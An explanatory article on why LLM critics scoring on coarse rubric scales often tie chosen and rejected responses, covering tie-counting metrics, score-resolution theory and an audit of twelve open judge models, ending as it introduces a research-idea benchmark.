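# Why LLM critics with coarse rubric scores can fail to tell preferred from rejected responses

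## How a critic's score becomes a preference

Developers rely heavily on large language models (LLMs) to grade text. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, or a critic when it rates one answer at a time. The critic receives a question, an answer and written grading instructions, and returns a score, often a whole number from 1 to 5. Software then compares the scores of two answers to the same question and treats the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. If the scores are equal, the comparison gives no preference. Such ties are common, even when people clearly favour one answer, and they affect both the data used to train new models and the answers that users receive.

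### Judges and rubrics

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) gave the practice of grading responses with an LLM its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. LLM judges are useful because open-ended questions have no answer key and human graders are slow and expensive. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Cost is still a large part of the appeal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that a preference label costs a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model.

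A prompted judge takes its criteria from a rubric written in its prompt, so a developer can change them by editing the text. A reward model, the other common kind of automatic grader, learns to output a number from a large set of past preferences. *JudgeStealer* (2026) explains that the training data therefore determine the model's criteria.

A well-documented rubric comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, who trained a single model, based on Llama 2 70B, both to write answers and to grade them. Their rubric is additive. The judge adds one point for each condition that the answer meets:

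1. It is relevant and gives some useful information, even if incomplete.
2. It covers a substantial part of the question, though it may not resolve it.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way, even if it reads like a blog post or a search result.
4. It reads as an AI assistant's own reply, direct, comprehensive and well organised, with at most slight room for improvement.
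5. It fits the question impeccably, contains nothing extraneous and shows expert knowledge.

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total. (An answer that earns no points gets 0, so strictly speaking the scale has six values.)

The wording of a rubric can matter as much as its length. Yuan and colleagues first tried an older five-point prompt that had the judge choose one of five described grades of quality. With the same model as judge, the scores ranked pairs of answers as humans did 26.6% of the time under the older prompt and 65.1% under the additive one. They attribute the difference to the model finding it hard to break one multiple-choice decision into separate questions about the answer.

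Many rubrics are far shorter than this. The one in *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) names four qualities (helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity) and labels the scores from 1, "very poor", to 5, "excellent". At the other extreme, Lambert describes checklists that a model writes for a single prompt, with a separate weight on each item.

### One answer at a time, or two together

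In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer without seeing the other. In pairwise judging, it sees both answers in one prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. In a hybrid of the two, it sees both answers together but gives each its own score.

Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that pointwise scoring might miss subtle differences between two particular answers. Pairwise judging has its own problems, the most obvious being that the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of answers. Four answers need four pointwise scores or six comparisons, while sixteen answers need sixteen scores or 120 comparisons.

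It also introduces slot bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a given position. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. Newer judges vary a great deal. Gondara and colleagues had three 2026-era judges compare an answer with itself, where the only sensible verdict is a tie. Two of them returned a tie in more than 95% of cases, and the third, a Nemotron model from Nvidia, did so in 42%. The usual precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if it wins both times, which doubles the number of judge calls and turns every inconsistent verdict into a tie.

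Developers still use pointwise scoring because it takes little compute, avoids position bias by scoring each response on its own, and produces a number they can store and reuse.

### What the scores are for

A preference dataset consists of triplets of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The Tülu Preference Mixture, a public example, contains 273,000 of them. Developers use such data to train reward models, or to train a language model directly with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Lambert points out that the chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, not correct, so both may be right or both wrong.

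A critic can be used at several points in this process, including to label new pairs. In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, the model writes four answers to a new prompt and scores each one. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, but the pair is dropped if their scores are equal. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) write the general rule as r(y_w) > r(y_l), which means that a pair exists only if the winner's score is strictly higher than the loser's.

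A critic can also check existing preference pairs. Human and machine labels both contain mistakes, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists verifying annotations and filtering noisy data among the standard uses of a judge. The critic scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and if the rejected response scores higher, the label is suspect.

The remaining use, best-of-n selection, involves no training data. A model generates n answers to one prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four answers of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector would pick the 0.90 answer. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the system picks at random, and the average quality of its pick is about 0.74.

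All of these uses subtract the score of one answer, s(B), from the score of another answer to the same prompt, s(A). If s(A) − s(B) is positive, A is preferred; if it is negative, B is. If it is zero, the scores give no preference, and the outcome depends on the rule for handling ties.

### A tie, worked through

Take an invented case. A user asks why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth.

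Answer A correctly explains that the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to go once round the Earth, but it leaves out why the two periods match. Answer B gives the same explanation and adds that the Earth's tidal pull slowed the Moon's spin until the periods matched. It then ends with an off-topic sentence about the phases of the Moon. Most readers would readily choose B.

A critic applies the additive rubric to each answer in a separate call. Answer A is relevant, covers most of the question, is useful, and is clear and well organised. Its omission looks like slight room for improvement, which is acceptable for the fourth point but not the fifth, so A scores 4. Answer B earns the same four points more comfortably and shows the expertise required for the fifth. However, its stray sentence is extraneous information, which disqualifies it from the fifth point, so B also scores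 4.

The difference is 4 − 4 = 0, so the scores give no preference. Both scores are defensible, and a careful human grader with the same rubric could have given them. The critic scored each answer separately, so the tie doesn't mean it found them equally good. A score of 4 covers a wide enough range of quality to include both a reply with a gap in its explanation and a fuller one with an unnecessary sentence. Yuan and colleagues had so many training examples with a score of 4 that they discarded some to balance the data.

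The same model might well choose B if it read the two answers side by side, but we can't tell from the tie alone whether it would.

### How to count a tie

Researchers usually evaluate a critic by running it on labelled pairs and counting how often its scores agree with the labels. Ties make that count ambiguous. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, a critic scores the chosen response higher in four, gives both responses the same score in five, and scores the rejected response higher in one.

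Strict agreement is the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, which is 4/10, or 40%, in the invented case. Lenient agreement also accepts equal scores, which raises it to 9/10, or 90%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures, which is useful because their difference is the pair tie rate, the share of pairs with equal scores. The tie rate is 50% in the invented case and ranged from 42% to 69% across the paper's twelve judges on a 1–5 scale.

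Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) use half-credit accuracy in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, scoring a correct winner as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a wrong winner as 0. The ten pairs then give (4 + 0.5 × 5)/10, or 65%. A system that settled every tie with a coin toss would reach the same figure on average. Girrbach and colleagues use these same proportions as a warning, since 25 of the 65 percentage points come from the coin tosses.

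Two artificial critics show what each measure rewards. One gives every answer a 4. The other guesses a winner at random and never ties.

| Measure | A tie counts as | Invented critic (4 right, 5 tied, 1 wrong) | Gives every answer a 4 | Guesses, never ties (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | 0 | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Lenient agreement | 1 | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Half-credit accuracy | 0.5 | 65% | 50% | 50% |
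| Accuracy on decided pairs | left out | 80% | undefined | 50% |

A developer could therefore describe the invented critic as worse than guessing (40%) or as excellent (90%) without misreporting any scores. Lenient agreement is the easiest measure to abuse, because a critic that gives every response the same score gets 100%. Accuracy on decided pairs, in the last row, also overstates performance, though less obviously. In Landesberg's main benchmark, a GPT-5 judge agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the pairs it scored differently. With half credit for ties, the figure fell to 55.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

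*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting the share of pairs with a decision, the accuracy on those pairs, and the accuracy with ties counted as errors. For the invented critic, these would be 50%, 80% and 40%, which show that it often gives ties but is usually right when it makes a decision.

Each measure suits a different job. Strict agreement suits a developer who labels new pairs and discards ties, because it gives the share of pairs that end up with a correct label. Lenient agreement suits a filter that deletes an existing pair only when the critic's scores contradict the label, because it gives the share of pairs that survive. Half-credit accuracy suits a system that picks one of two answers and breaks ties at random, because it gives the expected success rate.

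The labels themselves deserve some caution. Gondara and colleagues measured their judges against GPT-4's scores, so they speak of "agreement" rather than "accuracy". Two answers can also be equally good, but a dataset of chosen and rejected responses cannot record that, so a critic that rightly ties them still loses credit under the strict measure.

### Coarse scales, saturated scores and ties

People tend to run three things together when they complain that a judge "gives everything a 4".

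A scale is coarse when it offers few possible scores, such as the five on a 1–5 scale, regardless of which scores the judge assigns.

Saturation occurs when a particular judge gives most answers about the same score, usually near the top of the scale, whatever their quality. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a 1–10 scale. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models spread their scores over much of the range, while two Qwen3 models gave mostly scores near 10. All four used the same scale, so its coarseness cannot explain the difference. Ties can also be frequent without saturation. The three judges in the study by Gondara and colleagues made fairly full use of all five values on a 1–5 scale and still often gave tied scores.

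A tie occurs when a critic gives both answers in a pair the same score. Coarse scales and saturated scores make ties more common, but neither guarantees that a given pair will tie. A critic that gives nearly every answer a 4 will still score a good answer above gibberish, and two answers can get the same score even on a 100-point scale.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding values to the scale may help with coarseness, but it does little for a critic that would give 90% of answers the same score on any scale. The tie between the two answers about the Moon could have either cause. If the critic gives a 4 to one answer in five, the tie came from the range of quality that a 4 covers. If it gives a 4 to nine answers in ten, a tie was very likely before the critic read either answer. Telling these cases apart requires the critic's scores on many answers.

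## What a score on a fixed scale can and cannot carry

A judge can assess one answer as better than another and still give both a 4, because its assessment may vary by tiny amounts while the score it reports can take only a few values.

### From an impression to a score

Exam researchers have a standard model of this step, the graded-response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969. It describes how a student's ability turns into a mark on a short scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges, with the quality of an answer in place of the student's ability.

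In this version, the judge's impression of an answer equals the answer's quality plus some error. On a scale with K scores, K − 1 increasing thresholds divide the possible impressions into K intervals, one for each score, and the judge reports the score whose interval contains its impression.

Suppose impressions run from 0 to 10, and a judge with a 1–5 scale has its thresholds at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Impressions of 6.2 and 7.8 both fall between 6 and 8, so both score 4 and the gap of 1.6 disappears. Impressions of 7.9 and 8.1 score 4 and 5, so a gap of 0.2 becomes a full point. The two answers about the Moon could easily be like the first pair.

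When a judge gives two answers the same score, no later adjustment to the scores can recover the difference between the answers. Landesberg proves that calibration methods that stretch or squeeze a scale while keeping its order leave equal scores equal. The same is true of any formula that takes only the score as input, because the input is identical for both answers. Breaking the tie meaningfully requires new information about the answers or about the judge's reading of them.

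Thresholds can be unevenly spaced and can differ between judges. *AGORA* (2026), which uses the same model to combine the ratings of several judges, describes a lenient judge as one with low thresholds. A judge with thresholds at 1, 2, 3 and 9, for example, still has five scores available but would give a 4 to everything from mediocre to very good, which is more than half the range.

The error in the impression matters too. Choi and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, a setting meant to produce the same output every time, so the error is not a matter of luck between runs. It stands for whatever moves an impression away from the answer's quality, such as the exact wording of the prompt. A parameter called discrimination, written α, controls its size: the larger α is, the smaller the error. The probability that an answer of quality θ scores at least k is

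P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k))),

where β_k is the threshold for score k. The probability of scoring exactly k is the difference between this value for k and for k + 1.

With the same evenly spaced thresholds and α = 2, answers of quality 6.5 and 7.5 each have a 68% chance of scoring 4. If their errors are independent, the answers tie 49% of the time, the better one scores higher 44% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 7% of the time. Without error they would always tie, since both qualities lie between the thresholds at 6 and 8. A little error can therefore help separate two answers in the same interval, because it pushes the better one over the upper threshold more often than the worse one. A lot of error makes the scores nearly useless. *AGORA* notes that the ratings barely depend on quality when α is close to zero.

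### How often two scores coincide

The interval model explains a single tie. We can predict how common ties are across a collection using only the share of answers that receive each score.

Call these shares p₁ to p_K. Draw two answers at random from a large collection. The chance that both score 1 is p₁ × p₁, the chance that both score 2 is p₂ × p₂, and so on. The pool tie probability is the sum of these squares:

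T = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K².

If a judge can give K different scores, the probability T that two random responses tie is at least 1/K. T is the sum of the squares of each score's share of the responses. If we square each share's distance from 1/K and add the results, we get exactly T − 1/K, which can't be negative because it is a sum of squares. It is zero only when the judge uses every score equally often. A judge on a 1–5 scale therefore ties at least 20% of random pairs, and one that can only accept or reject ties at least half of them.

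Gondara and colleagues turn the tie probability into a measure of resolution by inverting it. The result, 1/T, is the number of effective levels: the length of an evenly used scale that would produce the same share of ties. For some invented judges on a 1–5 scale, the figures are:

| Share of answers scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Pool tie probability | Effective levels |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.20 | 5.0 |
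| 10%, 20%, 40%, 20%, 10% | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0%, 0%, 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The judge in the fourth row gives a 4 to 80% of answers, a 3 to 10% and a 5 to 10%. Its tie probability is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, so its five-point scale is equivalent to about 1.5 equally used levels. Although it uses three scores, it gives two random answers different scores less often than a judge that splits answers evenly between two.

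Nearly all of those ties are between two responses that both scored 4. If the judge spread the other 20% of its scores evenly over the four remaining values, the tie probability would fall only to 0.65, because the 4s alone contribute 0.64. However long the scale, a judge that gives one score 80% of the time gets the equivalent of at most 1.6 equally used levels from it.

This is why counting the values a judge uses can mislead. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), a study of the confidence scores that LLMs attach to their classifications, reports the number of distinct values alongside a separate measure of how evenly the scores spread, since a count treats a rare value and a common one alike. The gap between the two can be large: Gondara and colleagues found that a 0–100 scale was worth only 7 to 12 levels. (The range reflects two ways of calculating effective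 levels. The alternative, based on Shannon entropy, gives rare scores more weight and would put the judge in the fourth row at 1.9 levels. Only the version used here converts directly into a tie probability.)

When many answers share a score, a developer also has fewer places to set a cut-off. With the fourth judge's scores, a filter can keep the top 10% of answers or the top 90%. To keep the top 30%, it would have to fill two-thirds of the places by choosing at random among the answers scored 4. The same limit appears in the study of classification scores, where too few distinct values restrict the available cut-offs, however well the scores rank the cases.

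### Why answers to one prompt should tie more often

The pool tie probability is the chance that two answers picked from the whole collection, usually to different prompts, get the same score. A critic that labels preferences compares two answers to the same prompt, and these should tie more often because they are closer in quality.

Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Some prompts get good answers from nearly every model and others get poor ones, so the averages vary widely. In his main benchmark, where GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in scores. Two answers to the same prompt share an average, so only the remaining 26% can separate them. The typical gap between two scores grows with the square root of the variance, so answers to the same prompt typically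 differ by about half (√0.26 ≈ 0.51) as much as two answers from the whole collection. For the reference scores, which stand in for true quality, the share of variance within prompts was even smaller, at 19%.

Two answers to the same question can tie more often than two answers drawn from the whole collection. Suppose answers to easy questions score 4 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4, while answers to hard questions score 4 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. If half the questions are easy, the whole collection has 60% 4s, 20% 3s and 20% 5s, so two answers drawn from it at random tie with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. Two answers to the same question tie with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

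The direction of the change does not depend on these numbers. If the judge scores two randomly chosen answers to each prompt independently, they tie at least as often, averaged across prompts, as two random answers from the pool. The chance that both answers get a particular score is the square of that score's share. A score's share in the pool is the average of its shares under the individual prompts, and the average of the squares of those shares is never smaller than the square of their average.

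Real preference pairs are not always chosen at random. A developer who pairs the best of several answers with the worst, or a strong model's answer with a weak model's, widens the quality gap on purpose. The pair tie rate could then fall below the pool tie probability, so we have to measure both instead of calculating one from the other.

### The probabilities behind the printed score

The discussion so far has considered only the score a judge reports, but an LLM produces more information than that. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For the score, a judge might give 0.6 to "4", 0.4 to "5" and almost nothing to the rest.

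Greedy decoding outputs the most likely token and discards the probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi call the resulting score the mode. The alternative is the mean, or probability-weighted score, which is the sum of each score multiplied by its probability. If a critic gives a score of 4 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 5 a probability of 0.4, the mode is 4 and the mean is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4.

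*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), an early system for grading summaries and dialogue, uses the mean partly to deal with ties. One digit often dominated the scores, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, and models usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores for each text and used the frequencies instead. An average of 20 whole-number scores can move only in steps of 0.05, so texts can still tie.

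A judge may put some probability on tokens that are not scores, such as the first word of an explanation. If those tokens take up 10% and the formula ignores them, a mean of 4.4 falls to 3.96, which can create a difference between answers that is unrelated to their scores. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025), which combines mean scores with a longer scale, therefore normalises the probabilities of the valid scores so that they add up to one.

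The floor of 1/K thus applies to printed scores, not to everything the judge computes. Gondara and colleagues attribute the ties in their study to the scoring format together with greedy decoding. Even an accept-or-reject verdict becomes nearly continuous if we keep the probabilities. Two answers with acceptance probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 both come out as "accept", but the probabilities still distinguish them.

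### What the TrustJudge theorem proves

Wang, Song and colleagues argue for the mean with a theorem that two sets of score probabilities with different amounts of uncertainty can have the same mode but different means. Taking the mode can therefore lose information that the mean keeps.

The proof constructs two answers with the same printed score but different mean scores. For each answer, the judge assigns probability 1 − ε to a score m and ε to another score a, with ε below 0.5 so that m remains the most likely. The mean is then m + ε(a − m). If the two answers share m and a but have different values of ε, both get the printed score m, while their means differ by (ε₁ − ε₂)(a − m). This difference is nonzero because ε₁ ≠ ε₂ and a ≠ m. For example, with m = 4, a = 5 and ε equal to 0.1 for one answer and 0.4 for the other, the means are 4.1 and 4.4.

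A different pair brings out the idea more clearly. For one answer, the judge puts 0.6 on 4 and 0.4 on 5. For the other, it puts 0.6 on 4 and 0.4 on 3. Both print a 4, but the means are 4.4 and 3.6, nearly a full point apart. (This pair is not an instance of the theorem's construction, since both sets of probabilities are equally uncertain, but the arithmetic works in the same way.)

The theorem shows only that the mean separates some of the pairs that the mode ties, which is a narrower result than the phrase "information preservation" in its title suggests. Other pairs remain tied. For example, a judge that is certain of a 4 and one that puts 0.2 on 3, 0.6 on 4 and 0.2 on 5 have the same mode and the same mean.

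More importantly, the theorem shows only that the means 4.4 and 3.6 differ, not that the answer with 4.4 is better. The judge might lean towards a 5 for a worse answer because it is long or sounds confident. Ranking by the mean would then turn a tie into a wrong preference.

Assuming that token probabilities follow the graded-response model would fill the gap. A better answer would then have a higher chance of reaching every threshold, and therefore a higher mean score. For example, the two answers of quality 6.5 and 7.5 both have 4 as their most likely score, but their means are 3.77 and 4.22. However, Choi and colleagues fitted the model to printed scores, so their work does not show that token probabilities behave this way. Support for the assumption has to come from labelled pairs, such as those on which Wang, Zhang and Choi found that means usually outperform modes.

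### Three causes and their remedies

Under the theory, a tie between a chosen and a rejected response has three possible explanations, and each predicts a different result when a developer tries to break the tie.

A judge may give two answers the same score because its scale has too few values. In that case, its scores spread across the whole scale, the probability of a tie is close to 1/K on a scale with K values, and its underlying assessments of the two answers differ by less than the width of an interval. Adding values should then separate the answers, mostly in the right order, though with diminishing returns. Landesberg kept a judge's noise fixed and varied only the number of score levels. With 5 levels, picking the highest-scored answer achieved 40.8% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random choice. With 20 levels it achieved 54.9%, and with a continuous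 score 57.6%.

A judge may also use only some of the scores available to it. Choi and colleagues describe a judge that is offered five scores but gives only 3, 4 and 5, so a fitted model has two thresholds instead of four. The probability of a tie is then well above 1/K, where K is the number of scores on the scale. A longer scale will help only if it splits the crowded interval. Rewriting the rubric to distinguish between answers within that interval is more promising. Averaging over the judge's score probabilities may also help, if those probabilities lean in different directions for answers with the same printed score.

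The remaining possibility is that the judge has no reliable preference between the two answers. It may assess them as equal, or its assessments may have little to do with quality. A longer scale or a mean score can still produce two different numbers, but the better answer will get the higher one only about half the time. Fixing this requires a more capable judge or more information, such as a reference solution. If the answers are equally good, the tie should stand.

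A fall in the tie rate is therefore poor evidence that a remedy works. The more useful measure is how often the newly broken ties agree with the labels. Adding a random decimal to every score would remove nearly all ties, but the invented critic that tied five pairs out of ten would still average a half-credit accuracy of 65%. If a remedy instead resolved four of the five ties correctly and one wrongly, accuracy would rise to 80%.

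We often can't tell from scores alone which cause is at work. In the graded-response model, we can double the distances between all the answers and all the thresholds, halve α, and get exactly the same predictions. A judge that gives a 4 to 80% of answers may have one very wide interval, or it may have been shown answers that are nearly all alike. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) faces the same problem in estimating how strongly a judge's errors correlate with those of its reference raters. Adding raters with short scales doesn't solve it, because each has an unknown scale of its own, but using three or more references with finely graded scores does. With several judges on short scales, we can still see whether one judge's scores rise and fall with the others'. *AGORA* uses this to give an unreliable judge a low α, then compares its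 estimates with human ratings, since judges can also agree on the wrong answer.

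## How often judges give both answers the same score

A preference dataset records which of two answers is better, so we can count how often a judge ties them and, when it doesn't, how often it scores the better one higher. Girrbach and colleagues did this for twelve open models on 5,000 prompts from the Tülu Preference Mixture, using GPT-4's preferences as labels.

Nine of the judges are general-purpose models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters. The other three, Prometheus 2 (7 billion parameters) and two sizes of Selene, were built to evaluate text. Each judge read one response at a time, wrote detailed feedback and then gave a whole-number score. A single rubric covered everything from helpfulness to safety. On its 1–5 version, a 5 meant a "flawless" response, while a 4 meant one that was helpful and mostly truthful but might lack depth, completeness or precision. Both answers about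 the Moon would probably get a 4 under this rubric too.

### Twelve judges on the same pairs

The strict and lenient figures below are the published results for the 1–5 scale. The last three columns are calculated from them. Half-credit accuracy is the midpoint between the strict and lenient figures.

| Judge | Strict (%) | Lenient (%) | Ties (%, derived) | Half-credit accuracy (%, derived) | Right when scores differ (%, derived) |
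|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 50.0 | 93.8 | 43.8 | 72 | 89 |
| Llama 70B | 50.1 | 92.6 | 42.5 | 71 | 87 |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.8 | 91.3 | 51.5 | 66 | 82 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.9 | 88.0 | 47.1 | 64 | 77 |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.1 | 88.5 | 51.4 | 63 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 35.7 | 87.5 | 51.8 | 62 | 74 |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4 | 91.6 | 62.2 | 61 | 78 |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 29.1 | 86.2 | 57.1 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama 8B | 32.5 | 75.3 | 42.8 | 54 | 57 |
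| Selene 8B | 23.3 | 82.2 | 58.9 | 53 | 57 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9 | 85.9 | 69.0 | 51 | 55 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 20.6 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 51 | 52 |

On average, the judges tied 53% of the pairs. Even the two best gave the chosen response a higher score only half the time.

The tie rate alone is a poor guide to a judge's quality. The two Llama models tied almost exactly the same share of pairs, but the larger one was right on 87% of the rest and the smaller one on 57%. Phi-4's main weakness on this test was how often it tied. It tied 62% of pairs, more than all but one of the other judges, but it was right on 78% of those it separated and scored the rejected response higher in only 8% of all pairs, about as rarely as Llama 70B did.

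InternLM2.5 tied 69% of pairs and was right on just 55% of the rest, barely better than guessing. Prometheus was right on 52% of the about 2,000 pairs it separated, which is within the range expected from chance. Lenient agreement hides these weaknesses. InternLM2.5 scored 85.9% on that measure, close to Qwen2.5's 87.5%, although Qwen2.5 was right on nearly three-quarters of the pairs it separated.

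Correlation with reference ratings, another common way to validate a judge, can also fail to reveal differences in how often judges give tied scores. Girrbach and colleagues compared judges' 1–5 scores with seven sets of human or GPT-4 ratings from five benchmarks. Phi-4 had an average correlation of 0.58 and Llama 70B had 0.57, yet Phi-4 tied about 20 percentage points more of the Tülu pairs. A judge's scores can roughly track the reference ratings across a large collection of answers even if the judge often gives two answers to the same prompt the same score.

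### The same judges with ten scores

Girrbach and colleagues repeated the test with a rubric that described ten scores instead of five. Every judge gave tied scores less often, but the benefit varied. All figures in this table are derived, and each cell gives the 1–5 result followed by the 1–10 result.

| Judge | Ties (%) | Half-credit accuracy (%) | Right when scores differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
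| Llama 70B | 42.5 → 27.1 | 71 → 75 | 87 → 84 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.4 → 27.9 | 63 → 64 | 76 → 69 |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2 → 39.7 | 61 → 63 | 78 → 71 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0 → 33.8 | 51 → 51 | 55 → 52 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 60.3 → 30.7 | 51 → 50 | 52 → 50 |

InternLM2.5's ties halved, but its half-credit accuracy stayed at 51%. The share of pairs it got right rose by 17.4 percentage points and the share it got wrong rose by 17.8, so its extra decisions were no more accurate than chance. Llama 70B's share of right decisions rose by 11.1 points and its share of wrong ones by 4.3, so about 72% of its net new decisions were right. Across all twelve judges, the average tie rate fell from 53% to 36%, but average half-credit accuracy rose by less than one point.

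The published version of the 1–10 prompt describes ten scores but still includes an instruction to write an integer between 1 and 5. The judges can't have followed that instruction consistently, since many of their average scores were above 7. If they received the prompt in this form, the contradiction may have affected some judges more than others.

### Judges trained to evaluate

On the Tülu pairs, the Selene models, which were trained to grade text, showed little sign of separating answers better than general Llama models of the same size. On the 1–5 scale, Selene 70B and Llama 70B had almost the same tie rate and accuracy. Selene 8B tied far more often than Llama 8B (59% against 43%), and the two were right equally often when they separated a pair. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters mattered much more than the specialised training.

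The specialists did slightly better on other data. Girrbach and colleagues also ran seven of the judges on ten pairwise datasets with the 1–10 scale, breaking ties at random. Selene 70B averaged 78%, Llama 70B 76%, Phi-4 74% and Prometheus 66%. Prometheus reached 89% on PreferenceBench, a dataset from its own developers, but only 51% on RewardBench-2. Its training seems to have helped most on data similar to what it was trained on.

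### How far to trust these figures

Those ten datasets include a larger sample of 10,000 Tülu pairs, which we can use to check the agreement figures. If ties are broken at random, accuracy on this sample should be within about a point of the half-credit accuracy derived above. The two roughly match for the best two judges, Llama 70B (73% against a derived 75%) and Selene 70B (75% against 73%). The gaps for Phi-4 (72% against 63%), Qwen2.5 (73% against 61%) and Prometheus (62% against 50%) are too wide to be chance.

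Girrbach and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets of results. Both sets place the 70B models at or near the top and Prometheus last among the judges they share, so those rankings look reliable. The order of the judges in between does not look reliable, because all the general models scored 72% or 73% in the larger sample. The finding that Prometheus is no better than chance is also in doubt. InternLM2.5 was not among the seven judges, so it has only one result.

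The labels are another limitation because they come from GPT-4. When a judge disagrees with a label, either could be wrong. A judge could also score well by sharing GPT-4's biases, such as a bias toward a certain style.

The tie rates come from a single dataset. Llama 70B's accuracy with random tie-breaking ranged from 60% on JudgeBench to 88% on PreferenceBench, and its tie rate probably varies too, because paired answers are much closer in quality in some datasets than in others.

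### Scoring the same answer again

On the 1–10 scale, chosen responses often averaged above 8, and rejected responses averaged only slightly less. Qwen2.5 and Selene gave rejected responses an average between 7 and 8. With averages this close, a one-point change in either score can create, remove or reverse a preference.

Judges often gave the same response different scores when they scored it again. Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score every response ten times at temperature 0.7, which lets its output vary, and checked how often the scores matched the most frequent of the ten. The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 and Selene 70B, matched it 70–80% of the time, while Prometheus and Llama 8B matched it only 40–50% of the time.

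Suppose a judge gives an answer a 4 three-quarters of the time and a 5 otherwise. Two independent runs on that answer give the same score with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so if we compared the answer with itself, the judge would pick a winner 37.5% of the time. Some of the score differences in a single run are therefore random, and a judge with inconsistent scores can have a low tie rate partly for this reason. This may be why Llama 8B tied as rarely as Llama 70B.

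Girrbach and colleagues do not say how they used the ten scores to calculate the agreement figures. They probably did not average them, because an average of ten scores moves in steps of 0.1, and with scores this unsteady, exact ties would have been much rarer. Using one score per answer would also be hard to reconcile with Prometheus's 60% tie rate. Two independent scores can't match more often than one answer's most common score comes up, which for Prometheus was at most about half the time. (This assumes that the stability figures are for the 1–5 scale, which is also unclear.) Taking the most frequent of the ten scores would fit both the tie rate and the unsteady scores. If they did that, a developer who asks each judge only once should expect noisier results than those in the table.

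Repeated scoring makes a judge steadier without necessarily making it more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, 2026) sampled the same judge several times on pairwise comparisons and took the majority vote. On LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges, the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The extra votes hardly helped because the model kept making the same mistakes. Errors in repeated votes had a correlation of at least 0.94 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax's models.

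Recent commercial models also score inconsistently. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 score 220 machine-learning research proposals twice. In the second run, 18% of the proposals in its top 30% were different.

### Newer judges

The twelve judges in the Tülu audit are fairly old open models, and stronger judges might give tied scores less often. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, and little of it comes from pairs with a known preferred answer.

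The closest match is a benchmark of research ideas in *IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *IdeaReward* condenses papers into short anonymous proposals and pairs a better one with a worse one from the same field. In 1,580 of the pairs, a conference had accepted one paper and rejected the other, and reviewers had scored the accepted one at least half a point higher. In another 827, one paper had been cited at least twice as fast as the other.

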